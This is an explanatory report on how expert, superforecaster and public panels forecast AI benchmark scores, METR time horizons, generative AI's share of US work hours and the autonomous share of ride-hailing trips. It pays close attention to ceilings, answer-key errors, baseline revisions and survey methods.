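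Forecasters who predicted high scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, argued that AI companies train their models specifically to do well on it, that its tasks suit models that reason step by step, and that scores climb fast once they reach the middle of the scale. Forecasters who predicted low scores on Cybench, a computer security benchmark, tended to point to the difficulty of the tasks and did not extend the existing trend. Some also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

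### How a ceiling distorts the numbers

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far apart forecasts can be. Disagreement normally grows as forecasters look further ahead, and the interquartile range of the experts' forecasts almost tripled between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. It hardly grew over the following three years. By then, at least a quarter of the experts had forecast 90% or more, which left them at most ten points below the maximum. The limit can also hide wide disagreement about AI. Two experts may both forecast 95% for 2030 even if one expects AI to reach that score in 2026 and the other not until 2030.

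The ceiling also bends the path towards it. Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as only the hardest problems remain. A common formula for such a curve is the logistic function

*s* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *s* is the score at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the pace and *t*₀ is the moment when the score reaches half the ceiling. The score rises at the rate *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*/*L*), which is greatest at the halfway point. The quantity ln(*s*/(*L* − *s*)) rises by the same amount, *k*, every year, so a forecaster can extend it as a straight line and convert the result back into a score.

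With the experts' medians and a ceiling of 100%, this calculation gives a pace of about 0.9 a year from the baseline to the end of 2025, 0.5 a year over the next two years and 0.3 a year over the three after that. If the first pace had continued, the forecast would have been about 74% for the end of 2027 and 98% for the end of 2030. The medians therefore imply a much sharper slowdown than a ceiling of 100% would cause. Many experts may have been cautious about distant dates, and some may have had a lower ceiling in mind. If *L* is 80%, the implied pace is almost constant after 2025, at a little over 0.6 a year.

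A math benchmark's ceiling is probably below 100%, since mathematicians who write hard problems make mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no point. Such a ceiling may have limited scores on SWE-bench Verified, although the evidence is mixed. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. But Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and found that all the models it had run on the test had together solved 87%.

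People also prefer round numbers, which can affect results when a threshold falls on one. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts expect FrontierMath to reach saturation, the point at which scores are so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. (This figure is unrelated to the 23% in the dispute over the rapid scenario.) LEAP sets the saturation threshold at 90%. Because 90 is a popular answer, the share of experts whose central forecast for 2030 reaches the threshold depends on whether those who answered exactly 90 are included. If 16 of 100 experts answered above 90 and 14 answered exactly 90, the share would be 30% with the second group and 16% without it. Murphy and colleagues average the two counts, which would give 23% in this invented example.

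The summary figure of 23% averages the share of experts who answered above 90 and the share who answered 90 or above. It doesn't give the two shares separately, but the interquartile range limits what they can be. Since the 75th percentile is 90, about a quarter of the experts or more must have answered 90 or above. For the two shares to average 23%, no more than about 21% can have answered above 90, so at least 4% or so answered exactly 90. The 23% is based on central forecasts, so it isn't the panel's probability of saturation. An expert whose central forecast is 85% may well give saturation a 40% chance, but this count treats that expert the same as someone who thinks it impossible.

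### The first result

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. A few months earlier, the median expert had forecast 31%, and more than three quarters of the experts had given central forecasts that were too low.

The experts' forecast looked about right until late in the year. In mid-October, the best score Epoch AI had seen in a single run was still 29%. The record then rose by almost 12 points in two and a half months, as much as the median expert had expected it to rise between April and the end of December.

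The AI Digest's respondents did better, although they forecast earlier. Their median forecast was 40%, made when the survey page showed a best score of 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 appeared. (LEAP's later baseline was lower than 24%, presumably because LEAP counted only scores that Epoch AI had reported.) Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to be able to do every job by 2030, so they may have come close because they expected fast progress in everything. One question isn't enough to tell whether they had good judgment or were just optimistic in a year when optimistic forecasts happened to do well.

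### An answer key with errors in it

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much higher scores could go by counting the problems that any model had solved at least once. It ran GPT-5 on the test 32 times. The share of problems solved at least once grew from 29% after one run to 46% after 32, but the gain from each doubling of runs shrank steadily, from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

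Adding every other run on record brought the total solved to 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited repeated runs might add 13 points, bringing the limit to 70% for the models of that time. Allowing for faults in up to a tenth of the problems, it concluded that another fifth were beyond those models.

The allowance for faults was far too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags appeared valid. On June 12, after people had checked the results, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295, ten of them public.

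These numbers give a rough ceiling for the original test. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. If the right answer had been marked wrong on all 128 problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed, the limit would have been 57%. The real limit could be higher, because some errors were probably minor and because a model can make the same mistake as a problem's author and earn the point. Even so, much of the score that seemed out of reach for AI in October 2025 may have been impossible for anyone to earn.

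If a third of the problems had no reachable answer, the model that scored 40.7% had solved about 61% of the rest. The experts underestimated the score by ten points, and they may have underestimated the model's mathematical ability by much more. LEAP's background material did not include an error rate, although Epoch AI had published an estimate of 7% when it first released the benchmark.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, reports that correcting the problems raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models much the same. On the old problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's results work out to about 50% for Tiers 1 to 3. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in June 2026. The difference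 comes partly from a better model and partly from the corrections. OpenAI's access to the problems cannot explain Claude's score, because only OpenAI has it.

Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, doing as well there as on the easier tiers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* page ranks the model first on its index of mathematics benchmarks. LEAP's question leaves out Tier 4, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems has very probably passed 90% on the easier tiers too.

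### Two possible answers for 2028

The experts' forecasts were far too low on the corrected problems. By June 2026, the record was already 17 points above the upper quartile of their forecasts for the end of 2027 and 12 points above their median forecast for the end of 2030.

LEAP's organizers, however, promised that if Epoch AI changed the set, they would have leading models tested on the April 2025 version, which contains the uncorrected problems. That was a sensible way to keep the benchmark from getting easier or harder while a question is open, but applying it now would preserve the errors. A model that could solve every sound problem might score around 60% or 65%, close to the experts' median of 55% for the end of 2027. Their median of 75% for 2030 might then be out of reach for any model.

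The choice also determines which panelists did well. Suppose one expert's median forecast for the end of 2027 was 55% and another's was 90%. Under LEAP's quantile loss, the penalty at the median is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

| Test used | Assumed best score | Loss for a forecast of 55% | Loss for a forecast of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 60% | 2.5 | 15 |
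| Corrected problems | 95% | 20 | 2.5 |

Both outcomes are hypothetical, but both could plausibly describe the same model. The organizers could argue that a test with known errors produces no credible score and refer the matter to outside experts. Their rule, read strictly, doesn't seem to allow this, because Epoch AI still offers the old version.

For the last date, January 1, 2031, the more likely problem is that nobody will be running the test anymore. Epoch AI has already moved on to benchmarks made of problems that mathematicians haven't solved. One, announced in September 2026, consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each within a fixed budget, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The test needs no answer key, which could contain errors, but the translations of the problems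 into Lean may still contain mistakes. The highest achievable score is unknown, since no one can be sure that all 68 questions can be settled.

### Measuring in hours instead of percentages

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to measure AI on a scale that has no top. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with its time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it relies on estimates of the human time. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

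If *h* is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*. The 80% horizon is the length at which the formula gives 0.8, which works out at *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *β* is 0.5, it is only a sixteenth.

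Time horizons are measured on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and the human times come from people who are new to the material, as a freelancer would be. An 80% horizon of eight hours therefore would not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours or do 80% of an employee's daily work. The horizon is also an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

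In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, LEAP's organizers asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. They also asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Even odds of eight hours by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
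| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, but only about once every three years after that to reach eight hours by the middle of 2030. The experts' two answers therefore imply that progress will slow to about a fifth of its earlier speed after 2026. The two medians may come from different experts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the seven-month pace continued, the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

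On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert had expected a slightly longer horizon for the end of December.

### Why the horizon runs out of tasks

A time horizon can in principle grow forever, but to measure it METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. As the newsletter Understanding AI explained, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and METR's confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added the Mythos result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

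In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because the test had few long tasks left and many of their human completion times were guesses.

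The LEAP question concerns the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon and therefore further from the end of the task list. However, METR found that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. A few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A doubling would turn three hours into six, covering more than half of the distance to the eight hours that the median expert expected by 2030.

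The scale may also be uneven. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some past growth was easier to achieve than it looked, which gives forecasters a reason to expect slower doubling later. It is a weaker reason to expect a sudden slowdown after 2026, because Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range.

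On November 20, 2026, METR replaced its time horizon plot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also reports that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months. Cotra put the pace for 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Starting from the Mythos result in May, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in about October 2026 at the four-month rate and in early 2027 at Cotra's. Both dates are several years before the median expert's and earlier than the superforecasters' 2028.

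The extended test also includes work a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of real research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are still well short of an 80% horizon of eight hours in OpenAI's everyday research. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof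 that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do, because tasks that a computer can mark are tidier than real work. METR acknowledges this difference in its own explanation of the horizon. But the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so progress does not seem to have stalled. The dispute matters less for LEAP's question, which was about METR's measure, than for anyone who reads "eight-hour tasks by 2030" as a forecast about office work.

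## Forecasts of how much work is done with generative AI

In Wave 3, in autumn 2025, LEAP's organizers turned from what AI can do on a test to how much people use it in their jobs. Panelists forecast the percentage of US work hours that generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request, would assist at three dates. Murphy and colleagues report these answers from the experts:

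| Date | Median expert | Interquartile range of central forecasts | Median expert's own 25% to 75% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4% | 3% to 5.1% | 2.5% to 6% |
| End of 2027 | 8% | 5% to 15% | 5% to 14% |
| End of 2030 | 18% | 9% to 30% | 9% to 28% |

A tenth of the experts expected more than 40% of work to be done with generative AI by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Disagreement among the experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the spread of the 2030 forecasts.

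Nobody can observe the true share of work hours assisted by generative AI, so panelists had to forecast the estimate that a particular group of economists would publish. That estimate depends as much on the economists' method as on American workers' behavior.

### From survey answers to a share of hours

Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard run the Real-Time Population Survey, which now reaches about 5,000 American adults under 65 every quarter. They added questions on generative AI in August 2024. Their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, presented the results as the first nationally representative US figures on generative AI use at work and at home.

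The wording of the questions appears in slides by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*. Workers first say whether they use generative AI for their job. Those who do then say how often they used it last week (on one workday, more than one, or every workday) and how long they spent "actively using" it on those days (less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours). Because each answer covers a range, the researchers calculate the fewest and the most hours that fit it. They add up each figure across all workers, counting zero for nonusers, and divide each sum by the total hours worked.

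Here is the calculation for ten invented workers who each worked 40 hours over five days.

| Worker | Days used | Time per day | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every workday | 1 to 4 hours | 5 | 20 |
| B | More than one (two to four) | 15 minutes to 1 hour | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | One | Less than 15 minutes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seven others | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 400 hours | | | 5.5 (1.4%) | 24.25 (6.1%) |

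Three workers in ten used AI, but it assisted between 1.4% and 6.1% of their combined hours. Worker A accounts for more than 80% of the assisted hours at both ends of that range, so the estimate mostly reflects heavy users.

LEAP's rule is to take the midpoint of a range, here 3.7%, as the researchers do in their published series. But the midpoint is only a convention, and people who choose "one to four hours" may well be closer to one than to four, in which case the true share is lower. The geometric mean, a common choice when the top of a range is several times the bottom, would give 3.2% instead of 4.1% for the researchers' current late 2024 range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

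The midpoint also jumps when people cross into a higher bracket. If worker A's daily use rose from just under four hours to just over, the weekly range would go from 5–20 hours to 20–40, assuming that the researchers cap it at the hours worked. The midpoint would rise from 31% of A's week to 75% because of a few extra minutes a day. This hardly matters while few people use AI that much, but it could matter a lot by 2030.

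Respondents come from a panel of about 15 million people who signed up for paid online surveys, which is not a random sample of Americans. The researchers set quotas for age, education, income and other traits, then weight the answers to match the government's labor survey. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) report in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that the results agree closely with official data on earnings and hours, which the quotas didn't cover. The share of people using ChatGPT also agrees with other surveys, including one that sampled home addresses at random. These checks are reassuring about who uses AI, but they don't show whether people correctly remember how long they used it.

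### Users, hours, time saved and firms

The same survey yields several figures that are easy to confuse. The first row of this table comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others come from *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog.

| Measure | First figure in the series | Second quarter of 2026 |
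|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% |
| Work hours it assisted | 4.1% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% (fourth quarter of 2024) | 2.2% |

The 18% forecast for 2030 is a share of work hours, for which the comparable figure is 6.3%. The forecast can look far too low beside the 45% of American workers who use generative AI, but that figure counts anyone who uses it for their job at all.

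An hour of work done with generative AI saves much less than an hour. Researchers estimate the time saved by asking users how many more hours they would have needed the previous week to do the same work without it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 5.4% of their hours in November 2024, or 1.4% across all workers before a later revision. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a smaller saving among users, 3.8%, but the same 1.4% across all workers. About half of those users saved little or no time, and a few needed more time.

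Firm-based measures of AI adoption range from a tiny share to a large majority. The St. Louis Fed's post cites research in which only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI in February 2024, when many employees were using it on their own initiative. futureproof.work's *Generative AI Transforming the American Workforce*, a summary of a Federal Reserve report, reports that 78% of the labor force works at firms that have adopted AI. That figure counts every employee of those firms, though the employees who use AI can be a small minority. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, which covers firms in its own region, 34% of firms said that a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly.

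### A baseline that doubled

LEAP's organizers showed panelists a baseline of 2.0% for September 2024, which they described as the average of the range in a June 2025 study. The same page gave that range as 1.3% to 5.4%, which averages 3.35%. The 2.0% came from an older version of the study, whose range was 0.5% to 3.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*.

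| Version of the estimate for late 2024 | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First, September 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Second, early 2025 | 1.3% to 5.4% | 3.35% |
| Third, autumn 2025 | 1.6% to 6.6% | 4.1% |

The estimate doubled in about a year, although all three versions describe the same few months. For the second version, the researchers combined the August 2024 round with one from November and found that use was fairly stable between the two. The higher range therefore presumably comes from a change in the calculation.

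The cause of the next revision is clearer. In the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming describe an experiment from August 2025. They had always started by asking people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes about using it. This time they kept that order for one randomly chosen group and asked the other group straight away whether they used it. In the first group, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in the second. Among people who had heard of it, about the same share in each group used it, so the old order had missed users as well as nonusers. The researchers suspect that some people denied knowing about generative AI to avoid more questions.

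The researchers then gave users more weight in the 2024 rounds, which raised reported use by about five or six percentage points. The estimated share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week rose slightly less, from 23% to 27%, the figure in Bick and colleagues' revised abstract. The correction assumes that the bias was as strong in 2024 as in 2025. That is plausible because, when the researchers asked the questions in the old order, the share of people who said they had heard of generative AI barely changed between the two years.

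### The forecast for the end of 2025

The median expert forecast 4% for the end of 2025, slightly below the revised figure for a year earlier. Taken literally, this meant that use of AI at work would not grow in 2025, which hardly anyone on the panel can have believed.

The forecasts may reflect what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, even when there is good reason to move away from it. But panelists may instead have trusted the 2.0% and reasoned sensibly from bad information. To tell these explanations apart, the organizers would have had to show different baselines to different panelists at random. Either way, the episode shows how much a baseline can matter.

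How much the baseline revision mattered depends on how the panelists made their forecasts. Some may have added a number of points to the baseline, and others may have multiplied it. This table applies both methods to the revised baseline, using the growth in the median forecasts.

| Date | Median forecast | Adding the same number of points to 4.1% | Multiplying 4.1% by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
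| End of 2025 | 4% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| End of 2027 | 8% | 10.1% | 16.4% |
| End of 2030 | 18% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

The outcome for 2025 looks much closer to the third column than to the fourth. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports 5.7% for August 2025 in its account of the researchers' work, and the FRED Blog reports 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026. The researchers' November 2025 slides give a range of 2.0% to 8.1%, with a midpoint of about 5%. The share at the end of 2025 was therefore probably a little under 6%, which is above the central forecasts of more than three quarters of the experts but just inside the median expert's own range.

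The panelists had little chance of correcting the mistake because the researchers published their 2025 results and the revised 2024 figures, in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, on November 13, three days after the LEAP paper. The LEAP paper already used the new baseline and disclosed the old one.

These forecasts are hard to score fairly. If the share rose from 4.1% to 5.9%, it grew by about 44%. A panelist who predicted that growth and applied it to the 2.0% shown in the question would have answered 2.9%, three percentage points too low. One who expected use to triple would have answered 6% and been almost exactly right. For FrontierMath, the organizers promised to return to the original problems if Epoch AI changed them. For this question, their rule is to use a future edition of the study, regardless of what the researchers have changed by then.

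### What 8% and 18% would require

The forecasts for 2027 have held up better so far. The share of assisted hours rose by 2.2 points in the six quarters to the second quarter of 2026. Another six quarters at the same pace would bring it to 8.5% at the end of 2027, and growth at a constant percentage rate would bring it to 9.7%. The median expert forecast 8%. The close match may be partly luck, since a baseline that was too low and an expectation of growth that was too high would offset each other. A quarter of the experts had central forecasts of 5% or less, and the share is already above 5%.

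For the end of 2030, the same two calculations give 13% and 23%, on either side of the experts' 18%. A better way to judge that number is to split the share into two parts. If users and nonusers work similar hours, then

share of hours assisted = share of workers who used AI last week × share of those workers' hours that it assisted

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, and they must have used it for about 16% of their work hours. In late 2024, 27% of workers used it for about 15% of their hours, which came to 4.1% of all work hours. Nearly all the growth in that total share has come from new users, since the typical user's share of hours has barely changed.

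Workers who use generative AI now use it for 16% of their hours. Even if every worker used it that much, the overall share of work hours would fall short of the median expert's forecast of 18%. That forecast therefore requires people to use it for much more of their day. If 60% of workers used it weekly, they would have to use it for 30% of their hours. The public's median forecast of 10% would require only about 62% of workers to use it as much as current users do.

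Some occupations have begun to move that way. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) put the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in computer and mathematical jobs at 9.2% at the end of 2024 and 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The share dipped to 9.7% at the end of 2025, and these workers are a small part of the roughly 3,500 employed respondents in each round, so the latest jump may be partly noise. Even so, 18% for the whole economy would mean that the average American worker used generative AI for a larger share of their hours than computer and mathematical workers did in the second quarter of 2026.

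Panelists with low forecasts similarly argued that some jobs don't need AI. The evidence supports them for some occupations but not others. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the survey's authors, reports that 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI, compared with 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers. At least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80% of occupations, but more than 70% use it in only 16% of occupations. The column also reports that people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that reliance could grow as new users gain experience.

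The way the survey measures use could also keep the share of AI-assisted work hours low. Some panelists argued that when AI does a task quickly, the worker moves on to something else, so the share could level off while AI's importance kept growing. If respondents take the survey's phrase "actively using" literally, an AI agent that works for three hours while its user attends meetings adds only the few minutes the user spent giving it instructions. But panelists with high forecasts expected AI to be part of every email program and text editor, and a worker who counts all the time spent in them could report using AI all day.

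### Other surveys of AI at work

Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports that in Gallup's February 2026 poll of 23,717 employees, half used some form of AI in their role at least a few times a year, and 28% used it daily or weekly. In the same month, 43.4% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their job. Gallup's total is probably higher because it includes every kind of AI and people who use it only a few times a year. Regular use was higher in Bick and colleagues' next round, where 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, compared with Gallup's 28%. Bick and colleagues' weekly figure includes people who used it on only one day, and the two surveys also recruit respondents differently.

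Surveys can disagree about the direction of change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one series, by Hartley and colleagues, shows use of generative AI for work falling, while the other two show it approaching 50%.

AI companies' records of chats don't rely on people's memories, but they cover only users, so they can't show what share of all work involves AI. They also seldom include the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that official job descriptions list only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit with AI do so as part of another task, such as writing a report.

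These differences would matter to LEAP if the Real-Time Population Survey ended before 2030. The organizers would then look for a similar national survey that measures hours, which rules out Gallup's figures on how often people use AI. If they found none, they would use the panel's own nowcast. The experts' forecast for December 2025, made only a few months ahead, was close to a nowcast, and it was about a third too low.

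## Forecasts of the autonomous share of ride-hailing trips

The self-driving share of American ride-hailing trips is an estimate, because the companies keep most of their trip records private. The apps log every trip and the operators know whether anyone was driving, so the share should be easier to measure than AI use at work, which is estimated from what people remember.

### What counts as a self-driving trip

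LEAP's question about self-driving taxis covers 2027 and 2030 and counts only trips in vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above. SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). A Level 4 car needs no human to intervene while its system is on, but the system may work only in certain places or conditions, such as the mapped part of one city. Trips in a car that needs an employee ready to take over don't count.

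The share "in" 2027 could mean the average over the year or the latest figure at its end, and the organizers will use data available up to January 1, 2028. If the share doubles during the year, the average is about 72% of the year-end value, so a year-end share of 2% would mean an average of about 1.4%.

### 36,000 rides over 13.6 million

The organizers had to build the baseline from two numbers. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 36,000 a day. The organizers estimated that Americans took about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2024.

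36,000 / 13,600,000 ≈ 0.265%, rounded to 0.27%

This figure is labeled "Q4 2024", but it uses a Waymo number from April 2025. At the end of October 2024, Waymo was reporting 150,000 rides a week, which gives a share of 0.16%.

The date attached to the 0.27% baseline matters to anyone who extends the trend. Superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that yearly doubling gave forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Those figures are 0.27% doubled three and six times, which treats 0.27% as the share at the end of 2024. Counting from April 2025 leaves time for only 5.7 doublings by the end of 2030, and the forecast falls to about 14%.

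The estimate of total trips looks like a bigger problem. Uber's *2021-2022 US Safety Report* gives 1.1 billion US trips for 2022, or about 3 million a day. Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025) puts Uber's share of the US market at about 75%. If that is also its share of trips, Americans took about 4 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2022, and trips would have had to grow by more than 80% a year to reach 13.6 million a day in 2024. At a more ordinary 15% a year, they would have reached about 5.3 million in 2024 and 7 million in 2026. The baseline would then have been closer to 0.7% than 0.27%.

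Figures for California also suggest that 13.6 million trips a day is too high. Donnelly, a blogger who cites the state's regulator, puts Uber and Lyft's trips there at 300 to 320 million a year. That would be only about 6% of the organizers' national total, although about 11% of Americans live in California.

Whoever settles the question in 2028 may well use a more accurate total for ride-hailing trips. The measured share could then double with no increase in robotaxi trips, and panelists who scaled up from 0.27% would look too pessimistic even if they had judged the growth of robotaxis correctly. The organizers will rely on credible reports, such as the companies' financial results, and will consult at least three outside experts if those are inadequate. The financial results may well be inadequate, because Uber's headline trip count combines rides with deliveries and covers the whole world.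 Adding up company totals can also count some trips twice, since riders in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber.

Robotaxis can also make the ride-hailing market grow. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large fleets to draw people away from private cars and public transport. YipitData (2026), a firm that analyzes electronic receipts, found that established Uber riders who had started using Waymo averaged 25.3 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier, while riders who had never used Waymo took fewer trips than before. The sample had only 268 Waymo users, all in three regions and unusually heavy riders, so it is weak evidence about other riders. Market growth affects the robotaxi share because 20 robotaxi trips are 20% of the total if they replace 20 of 100 existing trips, but about 17% if they are added to the 100.

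### What the panel forecast

Murphy and colleagues report these central forecasts:

| Group | Median for 2027 | Interquartile range | Median for 2030 | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 3% to 15% | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 1% to 5% | 8% | 3% to 25% |
| Public | 5% | 1.6% to 13.3% | 12% | 5% to 29% |

The median expert gave a 25% chance that autonomous vehicles would provide more than 35% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. The public's forecast for 2030 was closer to the superforecasters' than to the experts', but its forecast for 2027 was not.

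The experts' two medians imply an oddly sharp slowdown in growth. The autonomous share would grow about 3.4-fold a year from the baseline to 7% by the end of 2027, then only 1.4-fold a year from 7% to 20%. The superforecasters' medians imply a gentler slowdown, from 2.1-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

Rapid early growth was a plausible assumption when the panel answered. Waymo had gone from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Had that pace continued, the autonomous share of trips would have reached about 20% by the end of 2027, so the experts already expected growth to slow considerably. Mayland suspected that AI's rapid progress had influenced their view of cars. He compared the technology to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, as companies expand city by city and deal with one set of rules after another.

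### One panelist's extrapolation

One expert or superforecaster who gave a high forecast showed the calculation behind it. Waymo had 1,500 cars and planned to have 3,500 in 2026, about 2.3-fold annual growth. At that rate it would have about 8,200 cars at the end of 2027 and 104,000 at the end of 2030. The 1,500 cars gave 36,000 rides a day, or 24 each, so the larger fleets would provide 196,000 and 2.5 million rides a day. That is 1.4% and 18% of the 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips.

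The panelist then adjusted the forecast upward, expecting that Tesla could deploy five times as many cars and that ordinary cars might have self-driving features by 2030. The unadjusted calculation leans heavily on the growth rate. This table starts from the same 3,500 cars at the end of 2026 and changes nothing else:

| Growth per year | Share at the end of 2027 | Share at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
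| 1.5-fold | 0.9% | 3% |
| 2-fold | 1.2% | 10% |
| 2.3-fold | 1.4% | 18% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5% | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.9% | 50% |

Forecasts of 2-fold and 2.5-fold growth imply nearly the same share for 2027, but they are 14 percentage points apart by the end of 2030. No growth rate in the table brings the share close to the experts' 7% for 2027, so reaching that figure would take more than Waymo growing at rates like these.

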